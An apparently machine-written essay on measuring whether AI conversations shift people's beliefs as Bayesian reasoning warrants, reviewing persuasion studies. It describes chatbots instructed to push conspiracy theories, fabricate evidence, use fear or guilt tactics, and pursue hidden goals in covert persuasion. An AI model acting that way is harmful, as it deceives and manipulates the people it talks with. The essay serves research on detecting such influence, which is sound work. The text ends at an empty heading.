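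Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that most people do not reason this way. In their basic theory, people pick the single best-fitting model and ignore both the persuader's motives and the persuader's freedom to choose a model after seeing the facts. When the economists relaxed these assumptions, by making people more skeptical or letting them average over models, their main results stayed qualitatively the same.

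The theory also predicts that competition between persuaders will leave people close to their priors. The winning interpretations make the known facts look unsurprising, and unsurprising facts give people little reason to change their minds. A chatbot that presented each side's best interpretation might therefore make its users appear to update too little, even though it hid nothing from them.

A new interpretation of old evidence is sometimes legitimate. For example, a chatbot might tell a resident to ignore the town's first two failed water tests because the town has since installed a new filter. That advice is good if the filter exists and works. A researcher can check when the town installed it, measure what the resident believed about it before and after the conversation, and score that change in the usual way. The researcher can also ask beforehand how likely the resident thinks it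 is that old tests no longer apply. If the chatbot offers only a claim that can't be checked, such as "things are different now", the researcher can use only this second method.

### Whether evidence fixes one rational prior

The careful investor's answer was 61% or 70%, depending on how likely she thought a change was before she saw any results. If only one starting opinion were rational, researchers could use it for everyone. Philosophers disagree about whether there is one. Defenders of uniqueness hold that a body of evidence supports exactly one degree of belief in any claim, while permissivists hold that it can support several.

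Uniqueness is attractive mainly because the alternative looks arbitrary. If the same results made both 61% and 70% reasonable, then something other than evidence, such as the investor's upbringing, would determine which one she held. Permissivists reply that reasonable people can differ over how much weight to give simplicity or caution, and that nobody has found a convincing rule for picking the one correct prior.

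The obvious rule, spreading belief evenly over the possibilities, gives different results depending on how we divide them up. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) discusses Hume's example of a die with one mark on four faces and another mark on the other two. The first mark has a probability of two thirds if we treat the faces as equally likely, but a half if we treat the marks that way. The faces are clearly the right division for a die. The right division is much less clear for water, where "over the limit" gets a half if the only alternative is "within the limit", but two thirds if we split "over the limit" into "slightly over" and "far over".

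Some philosophers accept that evidence constrains priors but don't rely on this rule alone. Wu describes Jon Williamson's approach, which requires people's beliefs to obey the laws of probability, fit their evidence, and otherwise avoid unsupported commitments. This answers the complaint that Bayesian priors are arbitrary. But Williamson doesn't use conditionalization for every change in belief, so a researcher who adopted his approach might have to change the benchmark's updating rule as well as its priors.

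Starting from each person's own prior usually avoids this dispute, but not when the result depends on the prior probability of an interpretation the person had never considered. In that case, the researcher can calculate the result for a range of priors. In the entrepreneur's case, the probability of success is between 57% and 80% under each of the five interpretations, so no weighting of them gives more than 80%. An investor who ended at 95% would therefore be too confident under any of these priors, but whether 70% is too high depends on the prior.

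### Questions about what ought to be done

Suppose a chatbot asks a town's residents how strongly they support replacing every lead pipe, even if water bills double. Omar and Petra both learn about the positive survey and correctly raise their belief that the water is over the limit from 30% to 63%. Omar's support rises from 4 to 7 on a ten-point scale. Petra's stays at 4, because she thinks poorer families could not afford the higher bills. Neither has misjudged the evidence. Support ratings are not probabilities, and two people who agree on all the facts can still rate the policy differently.

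DeliberationBench, by Hewitt and colleagues, compares the effect of AI conversations on people's views with the effect of deliberative polls, so it does not require a correct answer. In these polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, organizers ask a random sample of citizens for their views, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then ask for their views again. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people who disagree about which way opinion should move can still agree that deliberative polling is a legitimate way to move it.

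Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, including proposals to pay every adult $1,000 a month, to end greenhouse gas emissions from coal by 2035, and to let chatbots draw on past conversations without informing the user. Half of the 12 topics were about chatbots. They then had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed one of the topics, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers encouraged participants to treat the AI as a discussion partner and did not tell the AI to persuade them.

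Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the AI conversations. The association was statistically significant both for proposals on American politics (p = 0.02) and for proposals on AI (p = 0.01), and the control group showed no sign of it. The six models had very similar effects on people's views, even though participants rated some as clearly more accurate and enjoyable than others.

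Polarization fell in the deliberative polls but not in the AI conversations. The standard deviation of people's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell by 0.13 points in the polls. It rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations, although the difference from the control group was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not detectably change in the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more often than political opponents do, but their analysis does not confirm this.

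### What agreement with a deliberative poll means

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the models' influence seems broadly desirable, and they treat agreement with the polls as an initial reason to think so. They do not claim that chatbots change minds in the same way as deliberation, and they advise against training models to score well on the benchmark. They also accept that a chatbot could sometimes do better than a poll, for example by giving people information the poll left out. A large disagreement should therefore prompt an investigation, especially if the chatbot's influence benefits the company that made it.

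They acknowledge weaknesses in the standard. Experts must choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is completely neutral. Deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date, which is why the study left out immigration.

The main result is also limited because it compares average shifts. Suppose four people change their ratings of a proposal by +3, +3, −1 and −1 after talking with a chatbot, while four people in a poll each change theirs by +1. The average is +1 in both cases, but the chatbot may have driven people apart. Average shifts can therefore resemble those in the polls without the fall in polarization. Like a high R², an association across proposals does not show that the shifts were the right size. A chatbot that used flattery to move people in the same direction as the polls would also pass this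 comparison.

DeliberationBench is therefore better at detecting a model that pushes a whole population in an unusual direction than at judging how the model affected any one person. A Bayesian benchmark has roughly the opposite strengths, but it works only for claims that are true or false.

### Measuring the reasons behind a preference

Political scientists have another measure that needs no correct answer, which Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, applies to AI. For the Deliberative Reason Index, participants rate 20 to 40 statements about an issue, such as "clean water matters more than low bills", and rank several policies. The researcher takes each pair of participants and calculates how closely their ratings of the statements correlate, and how closely their rankings of the policies do. The index is:

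index = 1 − 2 × average gap between the two correlations

Omar and Petra can disagree about both the statements and the policies and still score well, because their different preferences match their different reasons. They would score badly if they gave the same reasons but ranked the policies in opposite orders. If the average gap across all pairs is 0.2, the index is 0.6. Flechtner reports that researchers have validated the measure in 19 citizen deliberations and that it reliably rises when deliberation succeeds.

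Flechtner used the index to study groups of AI agents talking with each other, not people talking with an AI. In 1,980 discussions among five agents, the conversation was comparable in quality to human deliberation, but the index rose only slightly, and mainly on the more tractable topics. Respectful and well-justified messages are therefore weak evidence that a conversation has improved anyone's reasoning.

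Researchers could ask people the same questions before and after they talk with a chatbot. A higher index afterward would suggest that their preferences fit their reasons better, but it would not show that the reasons were good. A chatbot could also raise the index by convincing everyone of the same falsehood and the policy it supports.

To catch that, researchers also have to ask about the facts. For the proposal on lead pipes, they could ask residents how likely it is that the water is over the limit, that new pipes would fix it, and that the work would cost more than a stated amount. Each of these claims has a warranted posterior, at least in principle. If Omar's answers to all three change by about as much as the evidence warrants and his support rises by 3 points, his new factual beliefs are a plausible reason for the rise. If his support rises by 3 points but none of these beliefs change,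 the chatbot may have persuaded him to care more about children's health, told him a fact that the researchers did not ask about, or flattered him. The researchers cannot use Bayes' rule to determine which of these happened.

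## Tests of belief change that need no likelihoods

A researcher needs likelihoods to calculate a warranted posterior, and nobody can estimate them well for much of what chatbots say. But some properties of Bayesian updating hold however strong the evidence is, and a researcher can check those using only the beliefs people report.

### Beliefs should not drift

Before Ana heard the survey result, she could work out how each possible result would change her belief. Her prior was 30%, so a positive result had a probability of 38% (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) and would raise her belief to 63.2%. A negative result had a probability of 62% and would lower it to 9.7%. The average of these two updated beliefs, weighted by the probability of each result, is 30%, the same as her prior.

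This is true of any evidence. If p is the prior, and the evidence turns up with probability a when the claim is true, then:

average posterior = P(evidence) × pa / P(evidence) + P(no evidence) × p(1 − a) / P(no evidence) = pa + p(1 − a) = p

Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. A Bayesian can be sure that her belief will change, but she can't expect it to rise or fall on average, because if she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she would already have a reason to be more confident today.

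He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test for language models. They compared the belief a model expressed at the start of its reasoning with the belief it expressed at the end, and fitted a line:

change in belief = slope × prior + constant

For a Bayesian, the slope should be zero. The models' slopes were often positive, which means the models tended to become more confident in whatever they leaned toward at the start. This happened in forecasts, value-laden questions and reviews of academic papers. Where the right answers were known, higher slopes were associated with less accurate beliefs.

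Regression to the mean can distort the slope when the test uses people's ratings. If people's true priors have a standard deviation of 20 points and their rating errors have a standard deviation of 10, a group of perfect Bayesians would have a slope of −0.2. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) therefore corrects the slope for measurement noise when it applies the test to AI agents.

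### Movement and uncertainty reduction

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derive another test from the martingale property. It uses two quantities:

movement = sum of the squared changes in belief

uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) at the start − p(1 − p) at the end

The uncertainty p(1 − p) is greatest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Suppose another resident, Quinn, reports 50%, 80%, 40% and 70% during a conversation. Her movement is 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3², or 0.34. Her uncertainty fell by only 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21, so she changed her mind a great deal but became only slightly more certain.

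For a Bayesian, the two quantities are equal on average, whatever the evidence is and however long the conversation lasts. The proof takes one line of algebra. If a belief goes from p to q, then:

movement − uncertainty reduction = (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The average of q is p, so the right-hand side is zero on average. It is positive whenever a belief above 50% falls or a belief below 50% rises. Excess movement therefore means that beliefs tend to move back toward 50%.

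In Ana's case, neither result of the survey would make the two quantities equal, but their averages match:

| Survey result | Probability | Belief afterwards | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38% | 63.2% | 0.110 | −0.023 |
| Negative | 62% | 9.7% | 0.041 | 0.123 |
| Average | | 30% | 0.067 | 0.067 |

This is why Quinn's path proves nothing by itself. She may have seen honest but conflicting evidence, with likelihood ratios of 4, 1/6 and 3.5, and a perfect Bayesian who saw it would have followed the same path.

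A single belief path is suspicious on its own only if it moves an extreme amount. Someone who starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth has an expected movement of 0.25. Movement can't be negative, so it can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time, or the average would be above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to 2.69. No single path can be suspicious for moving too little, though. In their example, a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. If he has an even chance of going 100 days without one, and does, a Bayesian's belief that he will win rises gradually from 50% to 100%. Total movement is about 0.003, while uncertainty falls by 0.25.

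An average over many paths is much more informative than a single path, but the paths have to concern many different claims. If 1,000 residents with Ana's prior all hear about the same positive survey, each correctly goes from 30% to 63.2% and has an excess movement of 0.13. Their average is just as misleading as a single path, because all 1,000 paths depend on the same survey result.

### Forecasters and markets

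Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and could revise their forecasts as often as they liked. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Among those who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half, so the tendency seems to be a fairly stable trait.

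Careless reporting also creates excess movement. If each report has a random error with a standard deviation of five points, the errors add an average of 0.005 to movement at each step. For beliefs near 50%, the errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 points to explain all of the forecasters' excess movement, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. Errors that large seem less implausible in a persuasion study, where people may rate an unfamiliar claim after every message.

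Averages can also hide errors in opposite directions. On Betfair, an exchange where people bet against each other on sports, Augenblick and Rabin found only about 5% too much movement overall. Augenblick and colleagues, who had found in their card experiment that people overweight weak evidence and underweight strong evidence, looked for the same pattern within games. They used more than five million bets on about 260,000 events in five sports, and treated the prices as probabilities. Nobody knows exactly how strong the news in a game is, but it usually becomes stronger as the end approaches. The researchers therefore divided each game into 24 periods and fitted a line across them:

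average movement = constant + slope × average uncertainty reduction

They did the same with options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Option prices imply probabilities for the index's level on a given date, and the data covered 955 such dates.

| | Constant | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0 | 1 |
| Five sports | 0.0009 to 0.0026 | 0.81 to 0.95 |
| S&P 500 options | 0.0065 | 0.68 |
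| S&P 500 options, adjusted for risk aversion | 0.0060 | 0.73 |

The positive constants mean that prices moved too much when there was little to learn. A typical constant for the sports equals the movement of a belief that rises three percentage points and falls straight back. The slopes below 1 mean that movement increased too little as the news became more informative. In basketball, prices switched from moving too much to moving too little around the end of the third quarter. In the options market, they switched about two weeks before the final date.

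Prices also depend on speculation and traders' attitudes to risk, so they are imperfect measures of belief. Augenblick and colleagues point out that other errors, such as neglecting the prior, can cause excess movement too. The method could still be applied to conversations in which people report a belief after each message. The researcher would have to group the messages by something known in advance, such as their place in the conversation, because grouping them by how much people's uncertainty fell would create a pattern even among Bayesians.

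### When a Bayesian should be expected to drift

The martingale property describes a person's own expectations about how her beliefs will change. A researcher who averages over real conversations will find that it holds only if people's expectations are right, including their expectations about what the AI will say, and in persuasion experiments these are often wrong.

Suppose participants start at 80% and think the chatbot will report a survey like Ana's honestly. They should expect a 68% chance of moving to 94% and a 32% chance of moving to 50%, which averages to 80%. But the researcher has told the chatbot to argue against every participant, so it always reports a negative survey to them, and they all drop to 50%. Their excess movement is 0.18, which looks like severe overreaction. Participants who start at 20% hear only about positive surveys, rise to 50% and have the same excess movement.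 The slope of change on prior is also strongly negative. Yet all the participants applied Bayes' rule correctly to what they had reason to believe.

Telling participants that the AI will oppose them solves only part of the problem. They would also need to know how strong a case the AI can usually make against true claims and against false ones. If they knew that, a weak case against their view should sometimes make them more confident, and increases and decreases in confidence would balance out over many claims.

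Drift can also be reasonable when the AI is honest, if the observer knows more than the participant. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that the town's water is over the limit. She gives the survey a 74% chance of coming out positive, compared with Ana's 38%, so she should expect Ana's belief to rise from 30% to 49% on average. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove more generally that, for a claim that is either true or false, an observer should expect new information to move a Bayesian's belief closer to the observer's own, without going past it on average. The expected shift is larger when the evidence is more informative. If the survey were right 95% of the time instead of 80%, the researcher should expect Ana to reach 77% on average.

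In *How We Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2025) tested whether people anticipate this. In the main part of the experiment, 202 participants rated factual statements, such as that rhino horn contains the same protein as human hair. They then saw an earlier participant's prior and predicted that person's average belief after a hint that was right 65% or 90% of the time, without knowing what the hint was. When the two priors were within five points, participants expected almost no drift. The average expected drift was not significantly different from zero for the weaker hint and was about four points for the stronger one. When the priors differed, participants expected the other person to move toward their own view, as the theorem implies.

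But they hardly distinguished between the two hints. By Bayes' rule, someone who is 90% confident should expect a person who is 30% confident to reach 35% with the weaker hint and 66% with the stronger one. Agranov and Detkova attribute the error mainly to participants' belief that other people respond little to the quality of evidence. An observer who believes this could easily be surprised by how far good evidence moves people, and mistake a reasonable shift for manipulation.

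A researcher who is nearly certain that the conspiracy theories in an experiment are false should expect Bayesians who hear good evidence to become less confident in them. The fall in belief that Costello and colleagues measured is therefore no sign of irrationality, even though anyone who knew the design could have predicted its direction.

The tests can also miss a serious problem. The 100 residents whose chatbot invented readings to fit whatever they said would pass both tests, although their conversations contained no information about the water. They became nearly certain one way or the other, but their average belief stayed at 30%, and their movement and uncertainty reduction were both about 0.21.

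One way around the mismatch is to ask participants before the conversation what they expect their belief to be afterwards, averaged over everything the chatbot might say. Someone who is at 80% and expects to end at 70% violates the martingale property, judged by her own expectations, whatever the chatbot then says. But many people would probably find the question difficult.

### The order of the evidence

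Under Bayes' rule, pieces of evidence add up in log odds, so their order doesn't affect the result. If a chatbot gives one group of residents the story about the sick girl and then the test results, and gives another group the same two points in reverse order, both groups should end with the same average belief. A researcher can check this without knowing how strong either point is. The AI's slant doesn't matter much, since both groups hear the same things from the same source.

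The test is good at detecting people who neglect their priors. A person's belief after the first point becomes the prior for the second, so someone who underweights priors also underweights the first point. Suppose people start at 50% and hear about one positive and one negative survey of equal strength, with likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4. They should end at 50%. If they give their prior a weight of only 0.7 at each step, they end at 40% when the negative survey comes last and at 60% when the positive one does. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) show in *Base-Rate Neglect* that such a person's beliefs reflect the most recent evidence, and that evidence for a claim can make her less confident in it. With the same weight of 0.7, someone who starts at 90% and hears the story about the girl would fall to 85%.

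People who overweight or underweight every piece of evidence by the same factor pass the order test, because the total weight they give the evidence is wrong by that factor in either order. *Divisible Updating* describes a class of rules that allow overreaction and underreaction but keep many useful properties of Bayes' rule. Under these rules, a person's beliefs still converge on the truth if the person understands the evidence correctly, but the beliefs are no longer a martingale.

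Some theories of updating allow the order of evidence to matter. Zhao (2022), in *Pseudo-Bayesian updating*, studies information of the form "A is at least as likely as B", and requires order to be irrelevant only when the pieces neither reinforce nor contradict each other. For a strict Bayesian, order is irrelevant even when the evidence overlaps, but independent points make a cleaner test because people can understand each one without the others. The researcher should also randomize the order. If the chatbot chooses it, the order may be evidence too, since a speaker who opens with a weak point may have nothing better. A difference between the groups could also mean only that people were tired by the second message.

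### Which failures each test detects

Assuming that people have reasonable expectations about the AI, the tests compare like this:

| Failure | Average drift | Movement against uncertainty reduction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overweighting all evidence | Seldom | Too much movement | Missed |
| Underweighting all evidence | Seldom | Too little movement | Missed |
| Underweighting the prior | Seldom | Too much movement | Later points count more |
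| Starting from a wrong prior | Detected | Seldom | Missed |
| Being pushed from 50% to 75%, whatever the evidence | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Ignoring the evidence altogether | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Augenblick and Rabin simulated some of these failures, with 100 belief paths in each sample. When the simulated people gave evidence 85% of its proper weight, the movement test detected the problem in 63% of samples, and a test of average drift detected it in 8%. When they updated perfectly but started with a belief of 60% instead of the correct 50%, the movement test detected the problem in 6% of samples, and the drift test detected it in 52%.

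The movement test misses the push from 50% to 75% because 2p − 1 is zero when p is 50%, so the first change from an even prior always has equal movement and uncertainty reduction. If a study starts everyone at 50% and measures belief only once more, no result can fail the test. A person like Jamal, who skims past the evidence, also passes, because his reports look like those of a Bayesian who never received it. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to know what the chatbot showed him.

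## What AI persuasion experiments measured, and what a full test would need

Researchers who run persuasion experiments usually keep the transcripts, so they know what the chatbot told people. In several large experiments, they also checked whether the chatbot's claims were true, counted the claims, or looked for manipulative tactics. But they did not estimate the claims' likelihood ratios, so there is no warranted posterior to compare with the beliefs people reported afterward.

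### True claims and strong evidence

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory then talked with them, and they rated their belief again. In the first experiment, the chatbot was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Belief started at 55 on average. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it.

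If we treat the ratings as probabilities, a Bayesian would change their belief this much given evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 for the theory, or about 1.6 against it. The survey Ana heard about was stronger evidence than either. Whether people moved too far depends on how strong the chatbot's evidence was. It made about 13 checkable claims per conversation that bore on the theory. If the claims were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, they justified a rise from 55% to about 93%. If the chatbot would have found 13 such claims for any theory, they justified almost no change.

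The researchers instead measured how accurate the claims were, using a language model with web access. In the third experiment, they told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In conversations promoting a theory, 5.9% of claims were false, compared with 22.8% in the second experiment, which had no such instruction. Belief rose by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while arguments against the theories remained about as effective. Part of the difference came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, about 15% of the total. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its earlier effect.

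People therefore became more confident in theories that were nearly all false, even though most of what they heard was true. Costello and colleagues suggest that the chatbot selected suggestive facts and left out context. A true claim can provide no evidence for a theory, in which case its likelihood ratio is 1. For example, governments have run secret programs, but this is equally true whether or not airplanes are spraying chemicals on the public.

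False claims were not obviously more persuasive either. In the fourth experiment, newer models had permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points with 41% false claims, while Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 points with 89% false claims. (GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, which lowered belief by 14 points.)

After the experiment, the researchers told misled participants the truth, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. Someone who only discarded the false evidence would have returned to their starting point. But going lower can be reasonable, because the rebuttals contained evidence against the theory, and a persuader who has to make up evidence probably lacks anything better. We would again need likelihoods to judge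 whether 5.8 points was the right amount.

### More claims, more persuasion

The best evidence on what makes chatbots persuasive comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. They had 76,977 people in the UK each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models were given various instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to moral values or provide facts and evidence. The instruction to provide facts worked best, moving people's agreement with a political statement by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

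More persuasive conversations were often less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to provide facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When told to use fabricated information, another model made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

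Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In the experiments on political attitudes, AI beat every group, including 56 elite debaters, whom it beat by 4.6 points. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than coached debaters.

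Across 13 groups of conversations, the logarithm of the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false, because the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly they felt that the other side had lied or made things up.

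### Weighing claims or counting them

The finding that people are persuaded more when given more information fits the view that they reason from evidence. A Bayesian who hears more independent claims for a conclusion should move further toward it. In *The levers of political persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues connect their results to earlier research on human persuaders that supports an "informational (quasi-Bayesian) mechanism".

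A Bayesian should give more weight to stronger claims and less to claims that overlap. The study of expert persuaders offers three explanations for the effect of additional claims, but its data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may persuade people a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of how strong the case is.

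Treating the number of arguments for a position as evidence for it is sensible if good cases usually produce more arguments than bad ones. That is less likely to hold for a chatbot that can produce dozens of claims for almost any position, just as a chatbot with ten taps to choose from can almost always find a high reading. A person who kept counting arguments as they would in human conversations could then change their beliefs too much, even without any flattery or alarm.

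In the expert study, the AI limited to 12 claims moved people by about 10 points, and the unlimited AI, which made 25 more claims, moved them by only about 4 points more. We would expect these diminishing returns if the later claims mostly repeated the earlier ones and people allowed for that, but also if people stopped paying attention, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

The equal effect of true and false claims also does not show that people reasoned badly. Someone who cannot tell which claims are false has no reason to give the false ones less weight. If people know that the AI is often wrong, they should discount all of its claims somewhat, but the experiments did not measure how reliable people thought it was.

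A better test would vary the number of claims separately from their combined strength. Suppose a resident starts at 30%, and someone who only counts claims treats every claim as if it had a likelihood ratio of 1.41:

| What the chatbot presents | Combined likelihood ratio | Belief of someone who weighs claims | Belief of someone who counts claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim with a ratio of 4 | 4 | 63% | 38% |
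| Four independent claims with a ratio of 1.41 each | 4 | 63% | 63% |
| One claim with a ratio of 1.41, in four versions | 1.41 | 38% | 63% |
| Four true but irrelevant claims | 1 | 30% | 63% |

An experiment that adds only independent claims cannot tell the two people apart, because they agree about four such claims. Adding restatements and irrelevant facts would show the difference between them.

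### Manipulative tactics and the size of the shift

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation directly in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. The experiments covered public policy, investments and health supplements. One group talked with a Gemini 3 Pro model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked with a model that had the hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards.

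In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's messages contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it did not. People in both AI groups changed their views more than people who read the cards, but the two AI groups did not differ significantly from each other. This doesn't show that the tactics had no effect, because the two groups may have seen evidence of different strength. Suppose the messages written without instructions to manipulate warranted a change of 1 bit, while the manipulative messages contained less evidence and warranted only 0.4 bits. If both groups moved by 1 bit, the updating ratio would be 1 for the first group and 2.5 for the second, which means the second group moved 2.5 times as far as the evidence warranted.

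The card group's belief change doesn't show how much the AI groups' beliefs should have changed. In the policy experiments, the card group read six short arguments that the researchers had written in advance, while the AI groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. The conversations probably contained more information and different information, so a larger shift might have been warranted. Comparing the two AI groups with each other is closer to comparing a tactic with neutral delivery, but they didn't receive the same evidence either.

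The outcome measures also leave out the size of the change. The researchers recorded whether a person's view crossed the midpoint of the scale or became stronger, so a move from 49 to 51 could count the same as one from 10 to 90. The investment and health experiments would suit a benchmark in one respect, because the researchers invented the funds and supplements. They could have specified how often a good or bad fund would produce each piece of evidence, and asked for the probability that one fund would earn more than the other. Instead, they asked people how they would divide their money.

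A similar problem affects *The Hidden Puppet Master*, in which GPT-4o gave 1,035 people everyday advice, sometimes with a hidden aim such as making them more dependent on AI. The automated manipulation detectors may have failed to predict how far beliefs moved because the researchers compared the detectors' scores with the whole shift. A good detector should predict the excess, which is the part of the shift that the evidence doesn't justify. If honest conversations move people by 1 bit because of good evidence, and manipulative ones move them by 1 bit because of flattery, even a perfect detector's scores wouldn't correlate with the size of the shift.

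The researchers could not have calculated the excess for many of their statements, such as "Companies generally act in users' best interests", because there is no agreed test of whether they are true. They acknowledge that people may interpret such statements differently, and defend this as realistic because real manipulation also targets ambiguous beliefs. That is a fair point, but a Bayesian benchmark can only be calculated for a statement with a definite meaning.

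The study also tested whether language models could predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the first rating. The predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. Like a simulation of Grace, such a model predicts what people will believe, including any effects of flattery, so it cannot serve as a benchmark.

### The same answer in a different tone

A smaller experiment came closer to what a benchmark needs. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people to judge factual statements and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. For the factual statements, participants gave the probability that each was true, and the researchers knew the right answers. They also varied the tone of the responses without changing the content, using phrases such as "I'm not sure" in some, words such as "undoubtedly"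 in others, and neither in the rest.

Across both kinds of statement, people moved toward the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points when it sounded unsure, 15.6 when its tone was neutral and 13.2 when it sounded very confident. Including more facts, statistics and citations in the responses increased the shift by about 3.7 points.

Tone can be evidence of how reliable an answer is, so the effect of tone doesn't necessarily mean that people bypassed reasoning, even though the content was the same. If an AI is right 90% of the time when it gives a plain answer and 70% of the time when it says it is unsure, its answers to true-or-false questions have likelihood ratios of 9 and 2.3, provided it is equally reliable about true and false statements. People should then respond less to the unsure answers. In this experiment the AI was right about every factual statement whatever its tone, but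 participants did not know that. A Bayesian benchmark would need their estimates of its reliability in each tone, which are missing.

The experiment also shows why researchers should check whether participants understood the AI's position. In 19.3% of trials, participants moved away from the position the AI actually took. When Wu and colleagues instead measured movement relative to the position participants thought the AI had taken, the figure fell to 12.2%. More than a third of the apparent movement away from the AI's position may therefore have come from participants misunderstanding it.

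### From the laboratory to ordinary use

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged for people to receive the AI's message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 people to use a custom chatbot for twelve weeks, the first four without any persuasion. During the other eight, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

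The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. One reason for the difference is that 40% of the hidden persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics.

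Lack of exposure only partly explains the small effect. For people who received the hidden arguments, the researchers estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also much shorter. The sentences that named basic income had a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. A few sentences in a chat about something else may contain so little evidence that people should barely change their beliefs. We therefore can't tell from the small effect whether people updated too little or reasoned well.

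An updating ratio from a paid laboratory conversation measures how people respond once a chatbot is making a case to them, but not how often that happens. A tactic that doubles the effect of a conversation matters little if hardly anyone has the conversation. The field experiment is also limited, because it covered one issue and its hidden instructions were deliberately restrained. We can also learn little from it about people who raise a subject themselves and keep returning to it, as in the spirals studied in sycophancy research.

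### What nobody seems to have combined

There appears to be no published study that applies the whole benchmark to open-ended conversations between people and an AI, although research on AI persuasion appears so quickly that one could easily exist. Several studies contain some of the parts:

| Study | Open-ended conversation with an AI | Beliefs reported as probabilities | Likelihoods for the evidence | Same evidence, different delivery |
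|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, on conspiracy theories | Yes | Roughly | No | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, on 707 issues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, on expert persuaders | Yes | No | No | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues | No | For factual statements | No | Yes, for tone |
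| *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* | No | Yes | Yes | No |

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* comes closest to a full calculation, but it measured people's beliefs about how often the AI was right, and the AI did not try to persuade them. Karabelnicoff and Madsen calculated Bayesian predictions for workplace emails, which participants read but did not write or answer. Atwell and colleagues applied Bayesian standards to the beliefs of language models, as did Samanta and colleagues.

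*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) also concerns models' beliefs. Human judges read conversations in which one model tried to persuade another, and on average they rated the second model's belief changes as reasonable in direction and size. If judges rated human participants' belief changes in the same way, their ratings could suffer from the bias that Cao and colleagues found.

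### A design for a full test

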